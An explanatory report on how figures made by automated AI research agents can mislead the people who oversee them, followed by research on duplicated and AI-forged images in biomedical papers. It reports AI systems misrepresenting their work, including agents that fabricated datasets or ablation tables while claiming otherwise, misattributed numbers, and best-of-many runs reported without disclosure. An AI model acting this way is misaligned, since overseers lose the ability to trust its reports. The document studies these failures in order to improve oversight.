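# Figures produced by automated research agents as an oversight risk

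## What does a research agent show the people who oversee it?

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps of a research project, such as running experiments, analysing the data and writing the report. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it chooses its own next step within at least one stage of the research, which excludes a chatbot that a person prompts through every step.

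The overseer is the person who uses the agent's report to decide what to believe or do next. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at that company still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) notes that elsewhere the decision may be to fund a line of work, adopt a method or publish a result. It adds that the people who read an agent's report often never see the code, the intermediate files or the logs behind it. A log, or trace, is the time-ordered record of what the agent did, including its commands, their outputs and failed runs. These readers see text, a few numbers and some plots. If a plot is wrong, the decision may be wrong too, and the report may contain no sign of the error.

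### How much of the work agents do

Agents now do a large part of the research at the companies that build them. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post proposed three measurements for the public to follow, including the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) took its headline number from the post. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the 26% refers to August 2026 and that the share in February was below 1%. An AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise, which is the level just below full autonomy. Claude was fully autonomous in none of the work Anthropic measured, but it was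 at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The 26% figure was itself partly produced by the kind of work it measures. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so anyone reading the figure is already relying on an AI system's analysis.

Code is easier to count. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported on the securities filing that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reported from the amended version that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each engineer's daily output in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Code volume tends to overstate productivity,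 though. Anthropic's mid-2026 essay *When AI builds itself* warned that an earlier figure of eight times almost certainly overstated the true gain.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI's research organisation has 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

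There is also one outside estimate, which measures pace rather than share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week examination of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

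### Why overseers rely on figures

Nobody could read all of this work as it happens. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that agents took in August 2026. One of its monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

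Overseers need something shorter than a log, and a good figure can show them thousands of values at once. It also reveals patterns that would be hard to see in a table of the same values, such as a curve that levels off or one experiment that behaves unlike all the others.

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much time a figure can save. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale for success ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. A chart with two bars would convey the comparison in seconds, whereas a person would need twenty 40-hour weeks to follow the agents' work at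 the speed at which it ran. But the chart would not show that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which Anthropic disclosed in words.

### An example: one hundred changes to a recipe

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory asks an agent to improve its recipe for training an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The recipe is a set of training choices, such as how many times the program goes through its training pictures. The agent tries 100 changes to the recipe. None of them helps, but neither the agent nor the overseer knows that.

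A **run** is one execution of an experiment with fixed settings, and the agent tests each change in one run. The **metric** is the quantity the agent uses to compare runs, here accuracy, the percentage of test pictures that the classifier puts in the right category. The **baseline** is the result a new method has to beat, here the accuracy of the unchanged recipe. The choice of baseline matters because almost any method beats a weak one. Ding and colleagues list a weak baseline among the reasons a paper by an AI system may contain no discovery.

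Training also involves chance, such as the order in which the pictures appear. The **seed** is the number that fixes these random choices, so runs that differ only in seed show the size of the noise. In the example, accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the baseline averages 80%, about two in three runs will score between 79.5% and 80.5%. **Held-out data** help guard against mistaking this noise for an improvement. They are pictures that the agent sets aside while it searches for a better recipe and uses only to test the one it has chosen.

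At the end, the agent plots a single line showing the best accuracy so far after each of the 100 experiments. The line can rise or stay level but cannot fall. The overseer has to look at it and decide whether to adopt the recipe that reached the final accuracy.

### From raw data to caption

That line begins as **raw data**, the records as the experiment first wrote them, before any cleaning, averaging or selection. For example, 100 runs on 10,000 test pictures produce a million answers. A fault in the raw data affects every later step. A bug may let test pictures into the training set, or a run may crash and the agent may fill the gap with a plausible value. The agent may even work on the wrong data. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes tests in which Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues found two automated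 research systems apparently doing this. The systems sometimes made up a dataset, analysed it, and stated in the final report that they had used the original. One of them reported accuracies of 95% and even 100% on a task where noise added by the researchers made such scores impossible. An overseer who has only the report can't check the raw data, but can still detect a fault from an impossible value if they know what values are possible, as Shah's team did.

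Next the agent turns the records into **cleaned data**, a usable table without duplicates or crashed runs. Some cleaning is unavoidable, but a run that malfunctioned can look much like one that merely scored badly, and an agent that removes both will raise the average of the rest. The overseer can sometimes catch this by counting. If a scatter plot shows 88 points from 100 planned runs, twelve runs are missing and need explaining. A best-so-far line helps less, because a run that doesn't beat the previous best wouldn't change the line anyway.

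The agent uses the table to calculate a **computed statistic**, such as an average, a difference between two averages or, in the example, a running maximum. Many figures also include a measure of uncertainty. An **error bar** is a line through a plotted point that shows how uncertain the value is. It may represent the standard deviation between runs or a margin around their average. Readers need to know which, because the margin is narrower. A **p-value** is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one obtained if the change had no effect. Many fields treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

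The agent may calculate a figure using the wrong metric, or measure accuracy on the same pictures that guided its search instead of on held-out ones. In the example, it tested each change with one seed, so there is no variation between seeds from which to calculate an error bar for any single change. The overseer sees the final value and usually its name, and can check simple arithmetic, such as whether a stated gain equals the difference between the two stated accuracies.

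The **plotting script** is the code that turns stored values into an image. It may load an outdated results file, smooth a jagged curve until the noise disappears, or contain numbers that the agent typed in by hand. The finished image can look the same in every case, so the overseer has to check the script and the files it reads. Outsiders often cannot do this. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% come with public code, but only 38% come with the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run.

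An overseer who is shown the **image** can see the whole figure. Flaws in how it is drawn are therefore visible in principle, though a hurried reader can still miss them. For example, on a bar chart whose vertical axis starts at 79.5%, a bar for 80.5% is twice as tall as a bar for 80%, and the only warning is the small number at the bottom of the axis.

The caption identifies the experiment and gives the number of runs and the meaning of the error bars, which the image alone cannot show. An agent can put a sound curve under the wrong description, or mention the winning change without the other 99 it tried. An overseer can notice that a caption omits the number of runs and ask for it, but nothing on the page would prompt them to question a wrong number.

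Checking a figure means tracing it from its caption back to the run. The **provenance** of a reported value is the recorded path back to the run and the raw data it came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reduce this to a question an overseer can ask about any number in an agent's report: "which run produced it?"

### Four ways for a figure to fail

**Fabrication** is reporting a value that no run or measurement produced. If the 63rd run crashes and the agent plots 80.4% for it anyway, the agent has fabricated a result. Fabrication can be hard to prove, because an agent may compute a value and never save it. For this reason, when Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched agents' files for the source of reported numbers, they labelled some "not found" rather than fabricated.

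**Misattribution** is reporting a real value as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. In one study, an agent wrote that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits, and an output file held the value 0.87487 under the same name, so that claim was sound. Another claim gave 0.1000 as the result of a particular encoder, a component of the model under test. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, and the human annotators judged that the number came from the wrong source. A simple search for the number would have passed both claims. In the study's hand-labelled sample of 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. All 18 papers came from one benchmark, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, but it is reason enough not to assume that every unsupported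 number was invented.

**Selective reporting** is showing some results and leaving out others because of how they came out. An agent that plots only its ten highest runs is reporting selectively, but one that decides in advance to plot every tenth run to save space is not. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and disclosed this only in passing or not at all.

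**Misleading encoding** means plotting correct values in a way that gives readers a wrong impression of size, trend or certainty. Examples include the bar chart whose axis starts at 79.5% and a smoothed curve that makes an erratic method look steady. An overseer who traced every value in such a figure back to its run would find no errors.

One figure can fail in several of these ways at once, and some figures are hard to classify. The line from the 100 recipe changes has no fabricated or misattributed values, since every value it plots is the accuracy of a real run. It may be selective reporting, depending on whether the agent also hands over the runs that set no record. It may also mislead the overseer, depending on what they take a rising line to mean.

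## How do automated research systems produce their figures?

Most research agents draw a figure by writing a script that passes the values to a plotting library, which places each point on the page. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the research process, rates ordinary result plots as the easiest scientific figures to automate, because they can start from structured data and code that runs. Diagrams of how a method works are harder, since no data file determines where the boxes and arrows should go.

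### The plot-by-code loop

A plotting script can run without an error and still produce a useless image. Labels may overlap, or thousands of points may be too crowded to tell apart. Many systems therefore run the script, check the image with a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text as input), and revise the script.

Poličar, Pevcin and Zupan (2026), in *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows*, built a version of this loop in which every step leaves a record. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, performs every step. It reads the description of a public dataset, decides whether the data could support a useful chart, and proposes ten charts. For each proposal, it writes Python code that draws the chart and records the variables, filters, averages and number of rows used. The model then examines the image and the code. If it finds a severe problem, it writes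 comments and uses them to revise the script. The workflow discards the chart after three unsuccessful corrections.

It discarded 725 of 2,228 charts in this way, about a third. The most common unresolved problems were low contrast, overlapping points, unreadable axes and unclear legends, all of which a person could spot without knowing the data.

Other errors can't be detected without the data. If the agent in the recipe example loaded an outdated results file, the chart could still show a plausible rising line and clear axes, and the checking model would have no basis for flagging the error. Poličar and colleagues acknowledge that their checks target readability and whether the chart suits its purpose, and cannot guarantee that the data are correct. Ding and colleagues point out that the checker judges whether the chart looks readable and plausible but does not recompute the plotted values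 from the data.

Recomputing the plotted values would often be easy. A second program could calculate the running maximum and compare it with the values that the script passed to the plotting library. Even the row count that Poličar's workflow records would help, since it would expose missing runs. Asking a model to read the values off the image is a weaker check. The best of the 16 models that Poličar and colleagues tested answered 92% of value-reading questions correctly, even though the researchers accepted approximate answers.

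Ding and colleagues find the same gap in neighbouring tasks. Some researchers use a language model to rate how helpful captions are to readers, but a caption with a wrong number can still be helpful. The model may also belong to the same family as the one that wrote the caption. When an AI system edits an existing chart, the standard measures of image similarity do not detect whether the edit changed the quantity shown. For tables, some tools attach a confidence level to each number they extract from an image. This helps a person decide which cells to check for misreading, but it does not show whether a legible number came from an experiment.

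In *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*, Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia (2025) treat each plot as a checkpoint. A vision-language model evaluates the plot against criteria generated for the field, including what a scientist would expect from the physics, and the agents use the result to correct their own errors. This can catch a bug that legibility checks would miss, such as one that produces a curve with a physically impossible shape. But it still tests only whether the plot is plausible, so an invented curve that matches the textbook would pass. An agent that revises its code until the plot meets expectations could also remove a real but unexpected result.

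### Plots drawn by image generators

An agent can also use an image-generating model to produce a plot instead of writing a script. Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *PaperBanana*, which presents an illustration system from Peking University and Google. The system's five agents find reference figures, plan the new one, style it, draw it and criticise the result. The drawing agent normally writes code for statistical plots. The researchers replaced that code with Nano-Banana-Pro, an image generator, and had a model grade both sets of plots.

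The plots made by an image generator scored higher for readability and appearance than those made with code, but lower for faithfulness to the data. Gemini-3-Pro graded both sets and wrote the code for the second, so it may have favoured its own work. However, the researchers also found errors when they inspected the generated images themselves. The image generator rendered simple plots faithfully but invented numbers or repeated elements in dense ones.

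Zhu and colleagues suggest using an image model to draw sparse plots and code to draw dense ones. Even when an image model's plot is correct, it has no plotting script, so an overseer can't trace how it was made from the data. The only way to check a bar is to measure it against the axis and compare the value with the source table.

In their tests on method diagrams, adding the styling agent raised the conciseness score by 17.5 points but lowered the faithfulness score by 8.5, because the polishing sometimes removed technical details. Rounds of criticism more than made up for the loss in faithfulness. The researchers still tell users to "reject blind reliance" on such systems and to keep rigorous human oversight of published illustrations.

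### The AI Scientist, from 2024 to 2026

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first system that took machine-learning research from idea to finished paper without human help. The team, mainly from Sakana AI and the universities of Oxford and British Columbia, gave the system a template for each topic, with working code for a small experiment and a simple plotting script. A coding assistant changed the code, ran a series of experiments and took notes after each one. It then edited the plotting script and wrote a note on what each plot contained. The system wrote its paper from the notes and the saved figures. Each paper cost about $15.

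This version of the system could not view images, so both its descriptions of plots and the automated reviewer's grading of the papers were based only on text. Some plots were unreadable, and one paper contained a plot that the system had made up. An early version of the instructions required every paper to include ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time to find out what it contributes. When the system had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of ablation results. The team says it solved this by telling the system to include only results it had directly observed.

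Lu and colleagues also manually compared the numbers in one paper's main table with the experimental logs, a check the system could not do, and found that they matched exactly, including the rounding. The same paper contained an error that tracing values back to their runs would not have exposed. It described a change "from 0.090 to 0.093" as a 3.3% improvement, on a measure where lower is better.

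Other faults arose in the experiments, before any plotting. In the language-modelling projects, where a model learns to predict the next character of a text, a few of the system's ideas subtly leaked the upcoming text to the model. A plot of the resulting scores could be accurate without showing any real progress. The team therefore advised people to check the implementation manually before trusting any reported result, and to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas.

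One of the flaws the team listed would help an overseer. The paper the team examined most closely reported the results of every experiment the system had run, including intermediate ones that a human author would normally leave out.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the first version's templates and added a vision-language model to check the figures. The system explores many variants of an experiment in parallel. For each variant, it writes and runs the experiment code and saves the measurements to files. A plotting script then reads those files and draws the figures for the model to check. If the model finds an unclear label, a missing legend or a misleading display, the system marks the variant as "buggy", as it does when code crashes.

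The figures also affect which experiments the system develops further. It uses a language model to choose among working variants based on their measured performance, the course of training and the quality of their plots. An experiment with a clean-looking plot can therefore get more attention than its data justify. However, the system reruns its best experiments with different seeds and plots the average and standard deviation, so readers can see how much the results vary.

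The vision-language model makes a second visual check during the writing. It receives a screenshot of each figure, its caption and the passages that mention it, and checks that they agree.

The team tested the system by submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The reviewers mostly wanted a better justification of the method and a wider range of tests.

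When the team read the paper themselves, they also found that one caption gave a wrong interpretation of its curve and that another figure clearly contradicted the paper's claim about which of two models did better. The vision-language model was meant to catch such mismatches but missed both. The team then examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. This overlap could undermine the accuracies in the paper, and inspecting the figures would not have revealed it.

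*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al.), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes both versions and explains more fully what people did in the workshop test. They did not edit any paper, but they selected the most promising outputs at every stage. Yamada and colleagues had reported that people picked three ideas from about forty, had the system carry out each one several times and submitted the best paper from each. The *Nature* article gives three criteria for the choice: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. None of these criteria required anyone to compare a figure with the raw data. Three of the researchers also read many of the papers and checked the code behind them.

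The researchers argue that the filtering only saved money, since the same papers would have appeared without it, among others. This is a fair answer to their question, which was whether the system could produce one acceptable paper. But an overseer who receives only the chosen paper can't tell how many attempts there were. The article lists incorrect implementations and duplicated figures among the system's common failures. It also warns that people will not be able to rely on such a system's output if AI systems continue to be confidently wrong.

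### Systems that start from a person's work

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that carries out a research idea supplied by a person. Agents with roles such as "PhD" and "ML Engineer" review the literature, plan and run the experiments, and write a report, which the user receives along with the code. During the experiments, a language model scores each version of the program from 0 to 1 on how well the code and its output fit the plan. The system keeps the highest-scoring versions and builds on them, so an error that the scoring model does not detect can carry through to the final results.

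A person may step in at each stage or not at all. *AgentRxiv* (2025), a later project built on the same system, distinguishes a co-pilot mode, in which people give feedback at predetermined checkpoints, from an autonomous mode, in which the output goes straight to automated evaluation. Its experiments were run in autonomous mode. Schmidgall and colleagues found that human feedback improved the papers overall, though with trade-offs in experimental quality and usefulness. The automated reviewer gave the papers 6.1 out of 10 overall, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. They concluded that automated scores need to be accompanied by human judgement.

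Jr. AI Scientist, from a group at the University of Tokyo, imitates a student who has just joined a laboratory. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a human mentor gives it a published paper with its source files and code. The system looks for a limitation in the paper's method, proposes a way to overcome it, experiments until it gets an improvement and writes a new paper. The human contribution comes mostly at the start, and it makes checking easier because the baseline is other people's published method, with code that an overseer can run. The stopping rule is less reassuring, because if a system writes its paper only after it has found an improvement, the main results figure will show one whether or not the method works.

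Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, repeats a short cycle in which it makes a change, tests it and keeps it if it helps. Kong and colleagues cite it as an example of running experiments at high throughput. It shows its progress by plotting the improvements it has kept, which is the kind of figure the agent drew in the recipe example.

### A-Lab and the disputed diffraction patterns

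All of these systems run their experiments on computers, so an overseer with the code can repeat a run. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory described in *Nature* in 2023, instead mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds, and its software has to identify the products. Its builders reported that it had made dozens of new materials, citing as evidence X-ray diffraction patterns that the software had fitted automatically.

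A diffraction pattern is a graph of how strongly a sample scatters X-rays at each angle. Every crystal structure produces its own set of peaks. The software proposes one or more structures, calculates the pattern they should give, and adjusts the calculation until it matches the measured curve as closely as possible. The resulting figure overlays the two curves, and a close match counts as evidence that the sample contains the proposed compound.

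Outside chemists disputed the fits. They questioned how compounds were identified from the patterns, so the claim could be wrong even if the measured curves were genuine. Two compounds with similar structures can give similar patterns, and a mixture can resemble a single substance when its peaks overlap. A fit may therefore look good even though the software has named the wrong material, possibly one that chemists already knew. Ding and colleagues credit the laboratory, as its builders do, with synthesising dozens of compounds, but they add that the later scrutiny showed how far its "success" depends on trustworthy identification of the products.

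The dispute shows that checking a figure against its raw data is not always enough. Replotting A-Lab's measurements would produce the same curves. To test the claim, a chemist would have to refit the patterns with other candidate structures or examine the sample by another method. The software's own assessment is a poor substitute for that work. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose builders reported that the language model GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated itself.

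## How common are faulty figures in published science?

The A-Lab dispute concerned one laboratory, but measuring how often figures are faulty across a field requires searching hundreds or thousands of papers. Most such searches have looked for altered or reused photographs in biology and medicine. They most often examine **Western blots**, images whose dark bands show which proteins a sample contains and roughly how much of each. Two separate experiments should never produce identical bands, so a repeated band is evidence that something went wrong.

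These investigators distinguish several faults. **Duplication** uses one image to represent two different experiments. It is a form of misattribution, because the image is real but at least one of its labels is wrong. **Splicing** joins parts of an image that were not next to each other in the original, such as two columns of a blot. **Beautification** cleans up an image, for example by painting over a stain. **Invention** fabricates image content, for example by copying a band into a column that had none.

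### The Journal of Cell Biology's check

In 2002 Mike Rossner, then managing editor of *The Journal of Cell Biology*, found manipulated images in a submitted article. The journal began to examine the images in every paper it accepted. Nature (2005) reported that a trained editor enlarged each image and looked for lines or smudges that might reveal a change, and Rossner then asked the authors for their original data. He estimated that roughly 20% of accepted manuscripts had at least one figure that the authors needed to remake. A news report, *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006), put the share at 25% of all manuscripts accepted since 2002. The journal's editor, Ira Mellman, said fraud accounted for 1%.

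The share is so high partly because the journal's rules are strict. Authors may brighten a whole image but not a single cell in it, and they may not remove a blemish. Most of those who broke the rules only wanted a cleaner picture and could supply an acceptable one. By 2008 the editors had found 250 papers with questionable figures and had rejected 25 of them because the changes affected what the data meant (Young, 2008, *Journals Find Fakery in Many Images Submitted to Support Research*). Checking the figures added about half an hour to the handling of each paper.

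In a case from another journal, a reader noticed straight lines beside some bands in a 2003 paper on cell death. The first author had moved a band to a different position on a blot and had used bands from one blot in two figures. He said that one change was a mistake and that he had made the others for clarity. He and the head of his laboratory went back to the original data and produced new figures, which supported the same conclusions, and the journal published the correction in 2004. Without the original data, readers could not have told from the faulty images whether the conclusions were right.

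### A search of 20,621 papers

The best-known measurement comes from *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016). The study covered 20,621 papers containing the phrase "Western blot", published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. Elisabeth Bik looked through every paper on the publishers' websites without forensic software. When two images seemed too similar, she changed their colours and contrast in an ordinary image viewer to compare them. Her two co-authors then reviewed each suspected case, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for about 90% of those she flagged.

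Inappropriately duplicated images appeared in 782 papers, or 3.8% of those checked. In 29% of these, the same image appeared twice unchanged. In 46%, the second copy was shifted, rotated or reversed. In the other 25%, someone had altered the image itself, for example by copying bands or groups of cells within it.

This 3.8% is compatible with *The Journal of Cell Biology*'s 25%. Bik and her co-authors did not count splices or beautification, which the journal's rules restrict or forbid, and they looked at published papers, after any screening. They found duplication in only 0.3% of papers in *The Journal of Cell Biology*, compared with 12.4% in the worst journal. They take the low rate as a sign that screening works. However, they did not measure how many images each journal's papers contained, and a paper with more images has more chances to include a duplicate.

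The rate was below 2% until 2002 and rose to 3.6% in 2003. Bik and colleagues suggest several causes, including image-editing software and researchers preparing their own figures instead of working with a professional photographer. The low resolution of older images may also have hidden some early cases.

The true rate in their sample is probably higher than 3.8%. They compared images only within a paper, so they would have missed a blot that an author had reused from an earlier article. They also left out bar charts and line graphs.

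### What image-matching software adds

People find it hard to remember an image from one paper while reading another, but software can compare the two. Imagetwin, a commercial program, compares images and parts of images in a paper with each other and with a database of about 75 million scientific images. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) lists it with two similar tools, Proofig and SnappShot, and notes that such systems can match flipped or rotated copies.

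A person still needs to check each match. At the American Society for Microbiology's journals, a specialist looks at each pair of images that Imagetwin flags, then overlays them in Photoshop, which subtracts the colour values of one from those of the other so that identical areas turn black. Adjusting the brightness can be enough to reveal changes within a single image. *The 1-h fraud detection challenge* (2021) gives an example in which this exposes the outline of boxes that its author had pasted into a microscope image.

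All these methods depend on a trace in the pixels, such as a join, a patch or a second copy. If a researcher photographs two separate areas of one tissue sample and labels them as coming from two animals, the pictures share no pixels, so neither a person nor a program can match them. Imagetwin can also miss a duplicate when scanning a whole document but find it when scanning the same figure at high resolution, or the reverse.

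Searches that use software tend to find more faulty figures. For *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023), David checked the journal's papers by eye and then with Imagetwin. Of 715 papers with relevant images, 115 (16%) contained inappropriate duplications. According to The Publication Plan's *Image duplication in scientific papers* (2024), the software worked up to three times faster than David, found nearly all the cases he had marked and found 41 more that he had missed.

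*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes the American Society for Microbiology's screening of 2,627 accepted manuscripts between March 2023 and March 2024. Staff found image concerns in 410 of them, about 16%. Of these, 248 involved duplication, 125 had unacknowledged splices, and 37 had images that were enhanced only in part.

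The society reports a duplication rate of 3.9% and concludes that the problem has not grown since Bik's study. But it gets 3.9% by dividing the 248 manuscripts by 6,416, which is close to the number its journals accept in an average year and so probably includes many with no image to screen. Among the 2,627 that staff did screen, the rate is 9.4%. Bik counted only papers that mentioned Western blots, so 9.4% is the fairer comparison. The higher rate still doesn't prove that duplication has become more common, because Imagetwin can find copies that Bik could not.

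The highest recent estimate is 40%, from *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies of subarachnoid hemorrhage* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025). The team examined 608 animal studies of treatments for brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) and judged 243 of them problematic, all but four because of images. In 133 articles, a figure overlapped with one in a different article, a fault that Bik's search was not designed to find.

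That 40% is not a fair estimate for science as a whole, because the team measured a field they already had reason to distrust. They had planned an ordinary review of treatments and turned to images only after noticing duplicates. At the other extreme, a 2018 study that used automated scanning on 760,000 articles put the rate of fraudulent image use at 0.6%. For biomedical papers with photographs, a rate of several per cent is well supported, but the exact value depends on the field, which faults the investigators count and how thoroughly they search.

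### Error or intent

Bik and colleagues could not determine with certainty whether the faults were intentional, so they considered the effort involved in producing them. An author can easily insert the same file twice by accident, but rotating a copy or cloning a band takes a deliberate step. On this basis, they wrote that at least half of the problematic papers had features suggesting deliberate manipulation.

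"The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications" also examined other work by the first and last authors on 559 problematic papers. For 39% of those papers, it found at least one more case of duplication in the other work. A dishonest author would produce this pattern, but so would one with a badly organised folder of images.

Journal editors can ask authors about faulty figures. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that most authors in their pilot were unaware of the problems in their figures. Some had put in a placeholder image while drafting the figure and never replaced it. Others had knowingly reused a control image, which shows the normal condition for comparison, without saying so. Mislabelled folders caused further mistakes. Only 12 of the 410 cases went to the editors for a decision, and the journals withdrew acceptance in six of them because the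 authors could not explain the problem or did not provide the original data.

Those six cases do not prove fraud, since an honest laboratory can lose its files. For the other 404, the journals accepted either original data or a satisfactory explanation, so the count of honest mistakes depends partly on authors' own accounts and may include some fraud.

A review of 960 papers in *Molecular and Cellular Biology* had similar results. Science Chronicle's *About 35,000 papers may need retraction for doctored images* (2018) reports that 59 of the papers contained duplicated images. In 42 of these, the authors could correct the duplication because it came from an error in preparing the figure. The journal retracted five. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018), the study behind that report, is the source of the 35,000 in the headline. That number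 is an upper estimate for the whole literature, based on five retractions at one journal.

Aquarius and colleagues argue that the problems in their field were too widespread, across too many institutions, for all of them to be innocent, and that every problematic article therefore needs an investigation. They did not try to determine whether each problem was intentional.

### Can experts recognise an AI-generated image?

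If an author makes a blot with an image generator instead of copying an existing one, there is no matching image to find, so reviewers have to judge whether the picture itself looks real.

Experts are not very good at telling synthetic microscope images from genuine ones. In *nucleAIzer* (2020), which used synthetic images to improve software for finding cell nuclei, pathologists and biologists recognised the synthetic ones about 57% of the time. Hartung, Reuter and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 816 participants, in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (2024). Each participant saw eight genuine and eight artificial images of mouse kidney tissue. Those with no experience of such images classified 54.5% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The 526 participants with experience classified 69.3% correctly, and ten of them made no mistakes.

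The experienced group consisted mainly of undergraduates, so professional pathologists might do better. But everyone in the test knew that some images were fake, a warning that reviewers of ordinary papers don't get. The generator's more convincing images came from a version trained on only 15 real photographs.

Newer image generators have made forged figures harder to detect. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 to change the result shown in each of 52 genuine images of Western blots and mouse tumours. A typical instruction was to keep the background but reverse the trend in a protein. They then showed the genuine and altered images to 24 active peer reviewers, all with PhDs and more than five years' experience. The reviewers were right 50.5% of the time. On average they caught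 38.5% of the forgeries and wrongly rejected the same share of the genuine images.

Luo and colleagues made an average of five to ten attempts at each forgery and used only the successful ones, so the test does not show how often a first attempt would pass. But a forger would also discard failed attempts. The study covers two types of image, and reviewers might do better on others.

The same team tested three commercial detectors, measuring performance by the area under the curve, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine image. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best detector reached 0.79, another called Is It AI? reached 0.73, and the third was at chance.

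Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, had tested Is It AI? on 48 blots made with an older version of ChatGPT and 48 genuine ones, and measured a score of 0.90. The lower score in 2026 is what one would expect if generators were outpacing detectors, but it doesn't prove that they are, because the two studies used different images and the company may have changed its product in between. Gosselin also found that Is It AI? caught 96% of the fakes when the blots had four columns, but 58% when they were cropped to two.

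A detector that catches nearly every fake is still of little use if fakes are rare and it flags many genuine images. On the four-column blots, Is It AI? also flagged 46% of the genuine images. If a journal received 10,000 blots, 50 of them fake, the detector would catch about 48 of the fakes but flag about 4,560 genuine blots. Only about 1% of its warnings would be right, and the journal would have to ask thousands of honest authors for their original data.

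### How long correction takes

In 2005 an editor at *The Journal of Clinical Investigation* spot-checked a blot by a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. The same bands appeared repeatedly, some flipped to look like new findings. The journal notified the Office of Research Integrity, the US agency that investigates misconduct in government-funded research. The agency concluded that she had improperly manipulated those images and others in papers for three more journals. Two of those journals had retracted papers by May 2008, when Young described the case. By then, other scientists had cited the papers dozens of times. The researcher admitted using Photoshop but said she had wanted to present the data better, not to deceive.

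The review of brain-haemorrhage studies began as a search for promising treatments to test in people. The Transmitter's *Image integrity issues create new headache for subarachnoid hemorrhage research* reports that the researchers were pleased to find hundreds of papers describing success, but then noticed that scientists had tested each treatment only once. None of the treatments had worked in patients. In July 2023 the researchers examined the blots in a random sample of 80 articles and immediately found duplicates.

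They posted their first report on 2 August 2023 on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and also wrote to the journals and publishers. They scanned the whole set with Imagetwin between February and October 2024. By their final count on 30 July 2025, almost two years after the first report, journals had retracted 19 of the 243 problematic articles and corrected 55. Another seven carried a formal expression of concern, and five had a notice that the publisher was investigating. That left at least 157 articles, nearly two-thirds, on which the journals had taken no visible action.

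Some journals had much less than two years to respond, because the team was still posting reports in July 2025. Aquarius and colleagues found that a problem remained, or noticed a new one, in nine of the 55 corrected articles. Many of the problematic articles had also gone unreported for years. The team was the first to flag 231 of the 243, the oldest of which dated from 2008.

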